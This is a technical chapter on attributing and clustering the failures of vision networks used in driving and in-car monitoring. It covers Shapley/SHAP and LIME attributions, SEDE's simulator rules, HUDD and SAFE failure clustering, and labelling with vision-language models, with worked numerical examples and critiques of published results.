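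The Shapley value is a solution from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. If F is a set of K conditions and v(S) is the miss rate when only the conditions in S are present, the share of condition k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of F that does not contain k, including the empty set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the conditions in S come before k when all K conditions are placed in random order. The second bracket is the rise in the miss rate when k is added to the conditions in S.

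With two conditions, both weights are ½:

- Darkness: ½ · (15 − 5) + ½ · (55 − 25) = 5 + 15 = 20 points
- Occlusion: ½ · (25 − 5) + ½ · (55 − 15) = 10 + 20 = 30 points

Each condition's share is its own effect plus half of the 20 points from the combination. The shares add up to the full rise of 50 points, as Shapley values always do.

This division is fair, but it doesn't predict how much a repair would reduce the miss rate. If retraining removed the effect of darkness, the miss rate at night would fall by 10 points for unobstructed pedestrians and by 30 points for occluded ones, not by 20 for either group. The shares also hide the interaction between darkness and occlusion. A detector that misses 25 per cent in darkness, 35 per cent with occlusion and 55 per cent with both has the same Shapley values of 20 and 30, even though its two weaknesses add up without interacting. Developers should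 therefore publish the four miss rates next to the shares, although publishing a rate for every combination becomes impractical with ten conditions.

### SHAP and correlated conditions

Computing Shapley values exactly requires a miss rate for every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million combinations, most of which will be absent from any test set. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values for a single prediction of a model. Here that model is the surrogate, which can predict a miss rate even for unrecorded combinations. To save time, SHAP can sample subsets of the conditions or use shortcuts for decision trees.

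When SHAP leaves a condition out, it fills in values from other frames and averages the predictions. Its starting point is therefore the average miss rate rather than the rate under normal conditions. If 10 per cent of pedestrians are in darkness and 10 per cent are occluded, independently of each other, the average miss rate is 8.2 per cent. Almost half of all misses happen under normal conditions because those conditions are so common, and the shares for a dark, occluded pedestrian do not explain those misses. For that pedestrian, SHAP divides 46.8 percentage points instead of 50 and assigns 18.9 of them to darkness.

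The calculation becomes less clear-cut when conditions are correlated. Suppose half of the pedestrians in darkness are also occluded, while the overall shares of darkness and occlusion remain at 10 per cent. The usual method ignores this correlation and fills in occlusion for only one dark frame in ten. A conditional version fills it in for one in two, as in the data, so it attributes part of the effect of occlusion to darkness.

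| Calculation for a dark, occluded pedestrian | Darkness | Occlusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, starting from normal conditions | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| SHAP, independent conditions | 18.9 | 27.9 | 46.8 |
| SHAP, correlated conditions, link ignored | 18.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| SHAP, correlated conditions, link included | 20.5 | 25.5 | 46.0 |

Both of the last two rows are valid. Ignoring the link shows more clearly what the surrogate's formula uses, but it relies on predictions for combinations of conditions that may be rare or impossible. Including the link keeps to realistic combinations, but it can give credit to a condition that the surrogate doesn't use.

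If two conditions always occur together in the data, no calculation can separate their effects. Suppose every crossing in the supplier's data has a street lamp and there are no lamps anywhere else. The crossing detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians on crossings and 30 per cent of the others. One surrogate could attribute the 29-point difference to the missing stripes, another to the missing light, and a third could divide it equally between them. All three would fit the data perfectly, and SHAP would correctly describe each of them. Separating the two effects requires pictures of unlit crossings or of lamps without crossings.

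Developers can sometimes separate the effects of different driving conditions by choosing which data to use. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which examines lidar detectors, excludes night scenes so that the rainy and clear frames don't also differ in lighting. This leaves 24 rainy scenes in its validation data, and the comparison can't show how rain affects the detectors at night.

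### Rankings from real driving data

Cao and colleagues' study of disagreements between camera and lidar detectors is the most detailed recent attempt to rank conditions with Shapley values. They trained a surrogate to predict whether a camera-only detector, a lidar-only detector, both or neither would find an object, based on the object's distance, direction, size, category, visibility and number of lidar points. The main analysis covers 187,544 objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

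Distance is correlated with almost everything else here. To judge how much the number of lidar points matters for a pedestrian 45 m away, ordinary SHAP would fill in values from nearby trucks with hundreds of points, which no pedestrian at that range could have. Cao and colleagues therefore take the replacement values only from objects in the same range of distances. Over the whole dataset, the number of points ranks first, followed by distance and category. Within the separate ranges, the order is different:

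| Distance | Objects that neither detector found | Highest-ranked property | Its share of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | Number of lidar points | 0.36 |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | Category | 0.23 |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | Size | 0.34 |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | Distance | 0.40 |

The overall ranking does not hold in any of these ranges. Even below 10 m, where the number of points also comes first, distance ranks only fourth. A team that used the overall ranking to plan new recordings could easily collect the wrong data. Distance probably ranks first beyond 50 m partly because that range has no upper limit, which leaves distance a lot of variation to explain. Similarly, when Cao and colleagues also separated objects in front of the car from those behind it, direction's share fell from 0.07–0.12 to 0.03–0.07. A low share therefore does not show that a condition is harmless, because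 the analysis may have held that condition nearly constant.

The top-ranked properties below 10 m and above 50 m were the same in two other datasets, KITTI and Waymo, and with other pairs of detectors. To test the attributions, Cao and colleagues replaced the three highest-ranked properties with their average for the range and measured how much the surrogate's prediction changed. The change was 5 to 34 per cent larger than with conditional SHAP calculated over all distances. They acknowledge that the test favours their method, because both use averages from within each range.

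The attribution is also two steps removed from the detectors. The surrogate has up to 1,000 rounds of decision trees with up to 255 leaves each, which is too much for anyone to read, so Cao and colleagues need SHAP to explain it. They also gave rare outcomes extra weight in training, so the predicted probabilities may not match the actual rates. The shares are useful for ranking properties, but developers shouldn't read them as percentage points of the miss rate.

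The ranking does not include weather or lighting. Cao and colleagues argue that a label for the whole scene can't explain different outcomes for two people in the same picture. They are right, but developers could still use such labels to find out whether misses are more common in rainy scenes than in dry ones.

Gannamaneni and colleagues instead searched for groups of pedestrians with high error rates. Their program tests each condition alone and in pairs, then ranks the resulting groups by error rate and size. Nine yes-or-no conditions produce 162 groups. For a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100k, the worst of the five top-ranked groups contained 14 per cent of the pedestrians examined and had an estimated error rate of 22 per cent, compared with an average of about 6 per cent. Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour appeared repeatedly in the top groups for both this detector and a segmentation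 network tested on street scenes from Cityscapes.

In Cityscapes, the hand checks confirmed only about 55 per cent of CLIP's "dark skin" labels. CLIP may be more likely to assign that label in a dim picture, so poor lighting could account for part of the apparent effect of skin colour. Gannamaneni and colleagues also removed small pedestrians before the search, because size would have dominated it, so the ranking of what matters applies only to fairly large pedestrians.

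Occlusion is a broad condition, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) breaks it down by body part for several specialised pedestrian detectors. At a threshold of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. People standing behind parked cars are a typical case of lower-body occlusion. The detectors also missed people with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent. According to the study, people waiting at crossings or traffic lights often stand with their legs together.

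That finding matters for the crossing detector. If people who step out from between parked vans have their legs hidden, the detector could miss them more often for that reason, even if the stripes have no effect on its output. A surrogate can separate the effect of the stripes from that of hidden legs only if the developer has recorded both whether each person is on a crossing and which body parts are visible. The data must also contain enough people with hidden legs on crossings and enough people in full view elsewhere.

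### LIME's weighted local fit

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, also explains one prediction at a time. It creates variations of the input, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, to the outputs. Variations close to the original count more. LIME chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

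where f(z) is the original model's output for variation z, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple, for instance by limiting the number of conditions it uses. The weight π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²) shrinks as the distance d between the variation and the original grows. The width σ determines how quickly.

For images, LIME usually creates variations by hiding parts of the picture, as D-RISE does. But it fits a regression instead of averaging scores, so it avoids crediting a region for the effects of other regions that happen to be visible at the same time. In the example of the four masks and the zebra crossing, a regression would recover the contributions of 0.6 for the person and 0.3 for the crossing.

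The same procedure works for conditions. The dark, occluded pedestrian, for example, has a miss rate of 55 per cent. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, each variation with one condition removed has a weight of 0.25, and the variation with both removed has a weight of 0.0625. Without a penalty, the best linear fit attributes 26 percentage points to darkness and 36 to occlusion. These add up to 62, more than the actual rise of 50, because LIME doesn't require the shares to match the total. The fit also predicts a miss rate of −7.8 per cent under normal conditions, but this error matters little because normal conditions are far from the original and so have a low weight.

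For a pedestrian in normal conditions, the same weights produce 14 points for darkness and 24 for occlusion. Both results are correct locally, since darkness does more harm when the pedestrian is already occluded. If all four combinations have equal weight, the fit gives 20 and 30, the same as the Shapley values. The result depends on the width σ, which the developer has to choose, so a LIME explanation is incomplete unless it states σ.

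A developer can hide part of a photograph but cannot easily change the scene from night to day. Applying LIME to driving conditions therefore requires either a simulator to render the variations or a surrogate model, in which case LIME explains only the surrogate. Both LIME and SHAP can query a model on unrealistic inputs, which also makes them vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### Trees and rules over simulator parameters

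In a simulator, developers can choose conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes simulated tests of pedestrian detection that hold some conditions fixed and vary others. The failures fell into three groups: children, pedestrians with low contrast or cluttered backgrounds, and fog. The fog test consisted of five runs per type of pedestrian. Five runs are enough to find a severe weakness, but there is a 77 per cent chance that they would miss a failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs.

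With a dozen parameters, engineers can't try every combination by hand, so they use a program to search for failures and a decision tree to describe them. The tree is a readable surrogate model that splits the test scenes by one parameter at a time, for example at a distance of 40 m. Each split makes the failure rates of the two resulting groups as different as possible. After several splits, each final group, or leaf, corresponds to a rule such as "darker than x and farther than y".

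Ben Abdessalem and colleagues applied this to vision-based driver assistance in 2018. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2018 work combined the tree with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising test scenes. During the search, the tree learns which regions are likely to be unsafe, and the search then concentrates on them. At the end, engineers receive the leaves as descriptions of the unsafe regions. Because the search favours failures, the share of failures among its scenes does not estimate how often the system would fail on the road.

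This approach explains failures in simulated scenes. Fahmy and colleagues wanted rules for failures on real photographs, for which no simulator parameters exist. Their method, SEDE, works in four steps:

1. It groups the real images on which the network failed, using patterns of relevance inside the network.
2. For each group, evolutionary searches generate varied simulator images with similar relevance patterns, then a second set in which each image is close to one from the first set and makes the network fail, and finally a close neighbour of each failing image that the network handles correctly.
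3. A rule-learning algorithm called PART finds parameter ranges that separate the failing images from the correct ones.
4. The simulator generates new images from these ranges for retraining.

The close neighbours in the second step provide pairs of failing and correct images that differ only slightly, which show more precisely where the rule's boundary should lie. If all the failing images showed a turned head and all the correct ones a straight head, the rule could place the boundary anywhere in between.

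PART builds a partial decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images, and repeats the process on the rest. The result is an ordered list in which the first matching rule applies. In one example, the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. Otherwise it succeeds if the head is turned by less than 13.34 degrees. The remaining rules cover the angles in between, where the network fails if the head is also tilted by more than 60 degrees. An engineer can check this condition and estimate how often drivers hold their heads that way.

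PART leaves out parameters whose ranges are the same for failing and correct images. SEDE adds them back, using the lowest and highest values among the failing images. These ranges help delimit the region, but they don't distinguish failures from successes, so an engineer shouldn't mistake them for causes.

Working with the supplier IEE Sensing, Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks that monitor people inside a car. Two classify head pose, and the third locates 27 points on the face. The team generated 500 new simulator images for each set of rules and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulator images. They also retrained each network and tested it on real photographs.

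| Network | Accuracy on random simulator images | Accuracy on images that match the rules | Accuracy on real images before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 51.65% → 56.15% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 51.03% → 69.68% |
| Facial points, simple simulator | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 80.06% → 86.14% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 sets of rules. This is good evidence that the rules describe unsafe regions, because the test images were new. However, those images came from the simulator, and the first network's accuracy was 87 per cent on random simulator images but only 52 per cent on real ones. The improvement after retraining is the evidence that the rules matter for real photographs. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because retraining with the same number of random simulator images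 lowered accuracy for two of the three networks, by 2.65 and 7.32 points.

The size of the gain is less certain. For every method, Fahmy and colleagues retrained each network three times and kept the version with the best accuracy on the test set, so the final figures are somewhat optimistic. For the head-pose networks, the real training images also show only one person, and the real test images show only one other person.

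SEDE started with 31 groups of failures but produced rules for only 26. For four groups, the search found no simulator images that belonged to the group. For a fifth, it found no failing images, possibly because the people in the photographs were wearing jewellery, which the simulator couldn't generate. The same limitation would apply to the crossing detector in a simulator where every road has the same markings.

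The searches are also slow. A realistic image took 100 seconds to generate, and the three searches took about 400 hours on average with the realistic simulator, compared with 80 hours with the simple one.

### Agreement with the network and recall of failures

Developers often judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original network. This measure is nearly useless when failures are rare. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 frames. A surrogate that always predicts "detected" agrees with the detector's outcome in 98 per cent of frames but identifies none of the failures.

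Now suppose a surrogate flags 500 frames as likely misses, and 120 of them are misses. It is wrong about the other 380 and about the 80 misses it didn't flag, so it agrees in only 95.4 per cent of frames. By this measure it is worse than the surrogate that never flags anything.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Recall of failures | Precision of its warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "detected" | 98% | 0% | No warnings |
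| Flags 500 frames | 95.4% | 60% | 24% |

Recall is the share of actual misses that the surrogate predicts, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Misses occur in only 2 per cent of all frames, so a precision of 24 per cent means they are twelve times as common among the flagged frames as they are overall. This ratio is called lift. Developers should report it together with recall, because a narrow rule can have a very high lift while covering only a handful of failures.

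In the camera and lidar study, Cao and colleagues report an association rule predicting that neither detector will find distant pedestrians with few lidar points. The rule has a precision of 82 per cent and a lift of 2.63. The lift is modest because 31.2 per cent of all objects are missed by both detectors. For nearby traffic cones with very few points, the lift for a camera-only detection is 7.79, mainly because such detections are rare overall.

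Cao and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each of the four outcomes their surrogate predicts. The average is 0.69, but the score is 0.81 for objects that neither detector finds and 0.45 for objects that only the camera finds, which make up 8.6 per cent of the data. A surrogate that always predicted "camera only" would score 0.16 for that outcome. The actual surrogate does better, but a score of 0.45 is a weak basis for a rule about when to trust the camera.

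These scores are meaningful only on data that the surrogate hasn't seen. Cao and colleagues therefore put all objects from a scene in either the training set or the test set, as SMIRK's developers did with frames from the same video. A stricter test of an individual rule uses new images that meet its conditions, as in the SEDE experiments.

The 80 misses that the second surrogate didn't flag also belong in the report. A further rule may explain some of them, and others may be random. But if the detector has a weakness that nobody recorded as a condition, such as a dependence on crossings, many of the resulting misses are probably among those 80.

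## Clustering failures to find their causes

Clustering doesn't require anyone to have recorded the conditions that might explain a failure, as a surrogate model does. A program sorts the images on which the model failed into groups of similar images, and an engineer looks at a few from each group to see what they have in common. If they share a characteristic that plausibly causes the failure, the group is a root-cause cluster.

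The clusters depend largely on how the program measures similarity. Two failing images can be similar because both are dark, or because the network responded to the same thing in both.

### How HUDD groups failing images

HUDD (heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of deep neural networks) uses the network's response. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed it with IEE, the supplier of in-car monitoring systems that later took part in the SEDE experiments. It works in six steps:

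1. The program runs the network on a labelled test set and keeps the failing images. For each of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes the relevance of every neuron in every layer.
2. For each layer, the program measures how far apart the failing images are and groups those that are close together.
3. It keeps the grouping from the layer with the tightest clusters.
4. Engineers inspect about five images per cluster and look for a common cause.
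5. The team collects new, unlabelled images, and the program selects those closest to the clusters.
6. People label the selected images, and the network trains again on the old and new images together.

The distance between two images a and b in the second step is

d(a,b) = √( Σᵢⱼ [Hₐ(i,j) − H_b(i,j)]² )

Hₐ(i,j) is the relevance of position i in feature map j for image a. The program first rescales the relevances in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Five of the six networks in the study follow AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its eighth layer has 256 feature maps with 169 positions each, so the sum for that layer has 43,264 terms.

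For example, suppose three neurons respond to legs, parked vans and headlight glare. Their relevances are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 for one missed pedestrian, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 for a second, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 for a third. The first two are 0.14 apart, while the first and third are 1.06 apart. The program will group the first two pedestrians, who were both beside vans, even if one street was wet and the other dry.

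The grouping starts with every image in a cluster of its own. The program then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. To decide where to stop, it calculates

W = (1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ · |Cⱼ| / |C|

where n is the number of clusters, Dⱼ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j, |Cⱼ| is the number of images in that cluster, and |C| is the number of failing images. Splitting the images into more clusters lowers W, at first quickly and then hardly at all, and the program picks the number at which the curve flattens. The layer with the lowest W wins.

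This comparison between layers is questionable because the distance is summed over all the neurons in a layer and so tends to be greater in larger layers. AlexNet's tenth layer has 4,096 neurons. If the typical difference per neuron were the same, distances in the eighth layer would be 3.25 times as large, and the program would select the tenth layer even if its clusters were no better. Dividing the sum by the number of neurons would remove this effect.

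The distance also compares convolutional layers position by position. That suits IEE's images, which show a cropped eye or head in roughly the same place each time. In a street scene, if two pedestrians were missed for the same reason but one was on the left of the frame and the other on the right, their relevance would appear at different positions and the distance between them would be large. A team with a pedestrian detector would probably have to crop the images around each missed person first. None of the six networks draws bounding boxes, so the team would also have to choose a candidate box and a score to start LRP from.

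### What the clusters contained

One of the networks classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions from a picture of one eye. Some clusters of its errors contained images where the pupil was barely visible, and others contained gazes close to the boundary between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, which the network labelled as various directions because it had no class for the centre. More training images can help with the boundary cases, but fixing the straight-ahead cases requires adding the missing class.

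To test the clusters more systematically, Fahmy and colleagues used simulator images, for which they knew the gaze angle, how open the eye was and other parameters. They counted a cluster as explained if at least one parameter met three conditions: it varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failing images, they had listed it in advance as a likely cause of errors, and its average in the cluster was close to a value they considered unsafe, such as the boundary between two gaze directions. For the gaze network, 13 of 15 clusters were explained (elsewhere the paper reports 16 clusters). For a network that recognises closed eyes, 8 of 14 were explained, and for one that classifies head pose, 15 of 17.

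The third condition is fairly easy to meet by chance. The gaze boundaries are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of one counts as close. That covers half of all possible angles, so a cluster around an arbitrary gaze angle has an even chance of passing. Head pose has two angles with similar rules. If both vary little within a cluster, the chance rises to about three in four, and about 13 of the 17 head-pose clusters would have passed by chance. The gaze result is clearly better than chance, but the head-pose result may not be.

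The clusters that failed this test are the best argument for the method, because they revealed features that nobody had listed as conditions and that a surrogate therefore could not have found. In the two remaining head-pose clusters, the faces had visible white teeth, which did not occur in the training images and stood out in greyscale. In the closed-eye network, some clusters contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no simulator parameter controlled.

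Still, a shared characteristic is only a candidate cause, because HUDD compares failures with one another and not with the images that the network handled correctly. If half of the drivers in the whole test set show their teeth, a cluster of failures in which the drivers show their teeth is much weaker evidence that visible teeth cause the failures.

Among 10,000 pedestrians with the mix described earlier, the invented crossing detector misses 95 of the 9,500 on crossings and 150 of the 500 elsewhere. An engineer who opens a cluster of misses away from crossings may see five people beside parked vans and blame the vans. The missing stripes are more important, but a saliency map cannot mark something that isn't in the picture. Comparing the misses with all pedestrians reveals the problem, because people away from crossings are 5 per cent of the pedestrians but 61 per cent of the misses. An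 engineer who suspects a characteristic after looking at a cluster should therefore count how often it occurs among the successes too.

### Selecting new images and retraining

Labelling is expensive, so HUDD limits how many new images people have to label. For each cluster Cᵢ, the program selects

Uᵢ = (|T| · s) · (1 − acc) · |Cᵢ| / |C|

images, where |T| is the size of the test set, acc is the network's accuracy on it, and s is a factor that the team sets according to its labelling budget. Fahmy and colleagues used 0.3. The gaze network had 132,630 test images and an error rate of 4.05 per cent, so the total is 132,630 · 0.3 · 0.0405, or about 1,611. The reported number is 1,615. The totals for the other five networks are also slightly higher than the formula gives, by about as much as one would expect from rounding up the quota for each cluster.

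The test set size times the error rate is the number of failing images |C|, which cancels out. The formula then simplifies to Uᵢ = 0.3 · |Cᵢ|, or three new images for every ten failing ones in the cluster.

Each new image goes to the cluster containing the failing image closest to it, or to the next closest cluster if that one has reached its quota. After labelling, the program duplicates images at random until every cluster is as large as the largest, so that rare causes count as much in training as common ones. For the gaze network, this increased the number of images from 1,615 to 4,192, or 262 in each of 16 clusters.

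Fahmy and colleagues compared the result with two baselines, for which they labelled the same number of new images but chose them at random. In one, they retrained the network on all of these images, and in the other, only on those it got wrong. They ran each procedure ten times.

| Network | Failing images | Clusters | Share to inspect | Accuracy before and after HUDD | Gain in points | Margin over the best baseline |
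|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 95.95% → 96.23% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.82% | 88.03% → 94.41% | 6.38 | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 44.07% → 68.13% | 24.06 | 1.40 |
| Facial points | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | 44.99% → 75.23% | 30.24 | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | 81.65% → 93.03% | 11.38 | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | 84.12% → 97.04% | 12.92 | 0.37 |

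HUDD's headline gain was 30.24 points, but random selection gained 28.84. Across the six networks, choosing images by cluster gained between 0.30 and 2.08 points more than labelling the same number of random images. For closed eyes, every HUDD run beat every baseline run. For facial points and eyeglasses, a HUDD run beat a run with all the random images only about 60 per cent of the time. For gaze direction, both baselines made the network slightly worse, which may be the strongest practical argument for choosing images carefully when a network is already good.

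Another doubt is that some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than new data. The head-pose network misclassified, on average, only about 13 of the 481 random images. The second baseline retrained it on those 13, duplicated to make 697, together with the original training set, and gained 22.66 points. Retraining starts from the existing weights, and none of the comparison runs simply continued training on the old images.

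Those 13 images also contradict the selection formula's assumption that the network fails as often on new images as on the test set. It failed on 56 per cent of the head-pose test images but on less than 3 per cent of the new ones. At that rate, the pool of 4,700 new images contained only about 124 failures, so the network must already have been right on most of the 481 images that HUDD selected. The difference may arise because the test images for head pose and facial points all showed one artificial face, while the new images came from two others.

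The clusters may well be more useful to a safety analyst than to a training engineer. For the gaze network, inspecting five images from each cluster means looking at 80 images instead of 5,371. The reduction is smaller for facial points because the program clusters the failures separately for seven parts of the face. Clustering took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, which is acceptable for an overnight run.

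### SAFE and general image features

HUDD works only with networks prepared for LRP. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) released the tool with two such networks, and developers have to prepare any other network themselves.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) introduced SAFE, which needs only the failing images. It passes them through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. VGG-16's internal features describe shapes, textures and objects in general, although it was not trained to recognise gaze or head pose. SAFE compresses these features and groups images with similar features. The network under test affects the grouping only by determining which images count as failures.

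SAFE groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. An image is a core point if at least a set number of other images lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other images within ε of them, and everything else is noise. Clusters can therefore be long and thin. For example, in a series of failing images showing heads turned by 40 to 80 degrees, the first and last may look quite different, but DBSCAN can link them through the images in between. An algorithm that represents each cluster by its centre might split the series into several clusters.

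SAFE chooses both parameters automatically. It sorts the images by the distance to their nearest neighbour and sets ε to the distance at which the curve of sorted distances bends sharply. It then tries several values for the minimum number and keeps the one that produces the most compact and best separated clusters.

The noise category is convenient but risky in safety work. In one example, ten failing images showed an eye in an unusual position. An engineer will see them as a cluster if the minimum for a cluster is ten or less, but the program discards them if it is higher. *Black-box Safety Analysis* considers a minimum above ten unlikely in practice, but a developer should still look through the discarded images, since a rare failure can be as dangerous as a common one.

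HUDD's creators assumed that five images per cluster would be enough and left a user study for later. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts in the SAFE user study could correctly identify the causes from five random images per cluster. This supports the inspection step, as long as the clusters are reasonably uniform.

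### Ninety-nine ways to cluster

Attaoui and colleagues then tested how much each part of these methods matters. They compared 99 pipelines, each combining one of eleven sources of features, one of three ways of handling the number of features, and one of three clustering algorithms. Eight of the sources were four general image networks, each with and without additional training on the images at hand. The other three were the layer that HUDD selects, an LRP map of the input pixels, and an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

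To know the right answer, they created failures on purpose. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by darkening or blurring them, adding noise, shrinking the picture, or drawing a mask or sunglasses on a face. Six networks took part, including one that predicts steering angles and one that locates other cars. A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that have the same injected cause:

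P = max_f |C_f| / |C|

Here |C| is the number of images in the cluster and |C_f| is the number of those images with cause f. A pipeline covers a cause if at least 90 per cent of the images in one of its clusters have that cause.

Pipelines that used general image features without additional training had a median cluster purity of 80 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those that used autoencoders, HUDD or LRP. If an engineer looks at five images from a cluster, the chance that at least three show the main cause is 94 per cent at a purity of 80 per cent and 76 per cent at a purity of 65 per cent.

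Attaoui and colleagues suggest that saliency maps miss causes that affect the whole image. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, the network may respond to different parts of each. The program would then put the two images in different clusters, even though blur caused both failures. A general image network responds to the blur itself.

This explanation is convincing, but it means that the choice of injected failures affected the outcome. Noise, blur, darkness and shrinking account for 24 of the 29 combinations of network and cause, and four of the six networks had no other kind of injected failure. Developers also need clustering least for these causes, because a few lines of code can measure how dark or blurred a picture is and record the value as a condition for a surrogate.

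For three networks, Attaoui and colleagues also examined failures already present in the test data, such as those with gaze angles close to a boundary. The following pipelines all use DBSCAN and UMAP, which compresses the features to two dimensions while trying to keep similar images together.

| Source of features | Coverage of injected causes, six networks | Purity for existing failures, three networks | Coverage of existing failures, three networks |
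|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 without additional training | 96.7% | 87% | 100% |
| Layer selected by HUDD | 76.7% | 92% | 91% |
| LRP map of the input pixels | 65.0% | 86% | 70% |
| Autoencoder | 54.6% | 83% | 76% |

For the existing failures, HUDD's features produced the purest clusters of all 99 pipelines, although they missed some causes that VGG-16 covered. Relevance may help most when the failure depends on which parts of the image the network relied on, and general features may help most when the whole image has changed.

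The clustering algorithm mattered at least as much as the features. With HUDD's features, coverage of the injected causes ranged from 4.2 per cent to the 76.7 per cent in the table, depending only on the other parts of the pipeline. The comparison also left out HUDD in its original form, because a preliminary test on one network had ruled out its merging algorithm. These results therefore do not show that SAFE beats HUDD in general. A team with access to its network could run both, since each needs only the images that failed.

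After additional training of the general networks, median purity fell to 40 per cent with the density-based algorithms and 27 per cent with K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The training images did not contain the injected failures, so the networks apparently lost features that would have revealed them.

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 pipeline, mainly because it handles uneven data best. When a cause accounted for more than 18 per cent of the failing images, the pipeline always covered it. For rarer causes, coverage averaged 85 per cent, and none of the pipelines did well when a cause accounted for less than 5 per cent of the images. A team that wants to find rare failures will probably have to collect more examples of them before clustering can help.

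The recommended pipeline covered 28 of the 29 causes but produced 174 clusters, about six for each cause covered. The K-means pipeline with the same general features and no compression produced only 19 clusters but missed 12 causes. Attaoui and colleagues calculate that 174 clusters save 91 per cent of the inspection work, assuming that viewing a cluster as a short animation takes no longer than viewing one image. If an engineer instead looks at five images per cluster, they inspect up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, and the saving may be as low as 56 per cent.

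### Searching by hand and predicting failures

Interactive tools leave more of the grouping to the analyst. VATLD, which Gou, Zou and colleagues presented in 2020, is a visual analysis system for traffic-light detectors. It learns to describe each traffic light with a small set of numbers that correspond to separate, recognisable visual properties, so the analyst can see how the detector performs as each property changes. It also searches for changes to these properties that make the detector fail. Unlike HUDD, which can only group failures already in the test set, VATLD can therefore produce new ones.

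ScrutinAI (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) lets an analyst filter test results with text queries on the recorded descriptions of each object, and select points in one plot to highlight them in others. Its case study was on pedestrian detection. If a cluster led an analyst to suspect that parked vans cause missed detections, the analyst could use such a tool to compare missed and detected pedestrians beside vans, a check that HUDD lacks. But the tool can filter only by descriptions that are in the data, so an analyst would have had to notice the teeth in the head-pose images without its help.

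In an earlier project, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang trained a second network to predict a steering network's error from its saliency map. The idea is that a steering network whose map highlights the sky is probably about to steer badly, so the second network can give a warning without knowing the correct angle. The results were preliminary, and the predictor doesn't identify the cause of an error, so an engineer still has to find out what the flagged images have in common. This method too could miss errors caused by blur or darkness if the saliency map still highlights the lane markings.

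### Naming the groups with vision-language models

HUDD and SAFE do not name their clusters. SEDE can describe clusters with rules, but only in terms of simulator parameters. Vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, can describe failures on real photographs. Instead of clustering failures first and describing the clusters afterwards, most methods that use these models first label every image with attributes and then search for combinations of attributes with a high error rate.

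The search by Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), described in the previous section, works this way on driving data with a fixed list of attributes. HiBug2 (2025) generates the attributes for the task automatically. Both methods label successes as well as failures, so they can compute an error rate for each group. The groups also have names from the start.

However, the names can be wrong. In the driving data, CLIP's label "young" was correct for only about 69 per cent of the pedestrians who received it. That is close to the 65 per cent median purity of the pipelines with autoencoders or saliency maps, and lower than the 80 per cent for general image features. The two measures differ, since one concerns a visible attribute and the other an injected cause, but both give the share of a group's images that fit its description. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models should label images more accurately.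 A team still has to check a sample by hand, because people have to look at the images to understand an unnamed cluster but may not look if it is already called "children at night".

The choice of attributes also limits what the search can find. A model that generates attributes for a pedestrian detector will probably suggest darkness, occlusion and clothing, and perhaps road markings, but a model is less likely to suggest visible teeth for a head-pose network. A developer can combine the two approaches by clustering the failures first, having a vision-language model describe what the images in each cluster share, and then labelling every image in the test set by whether it fits that description, to check whether the error rate is higher for the images that do.

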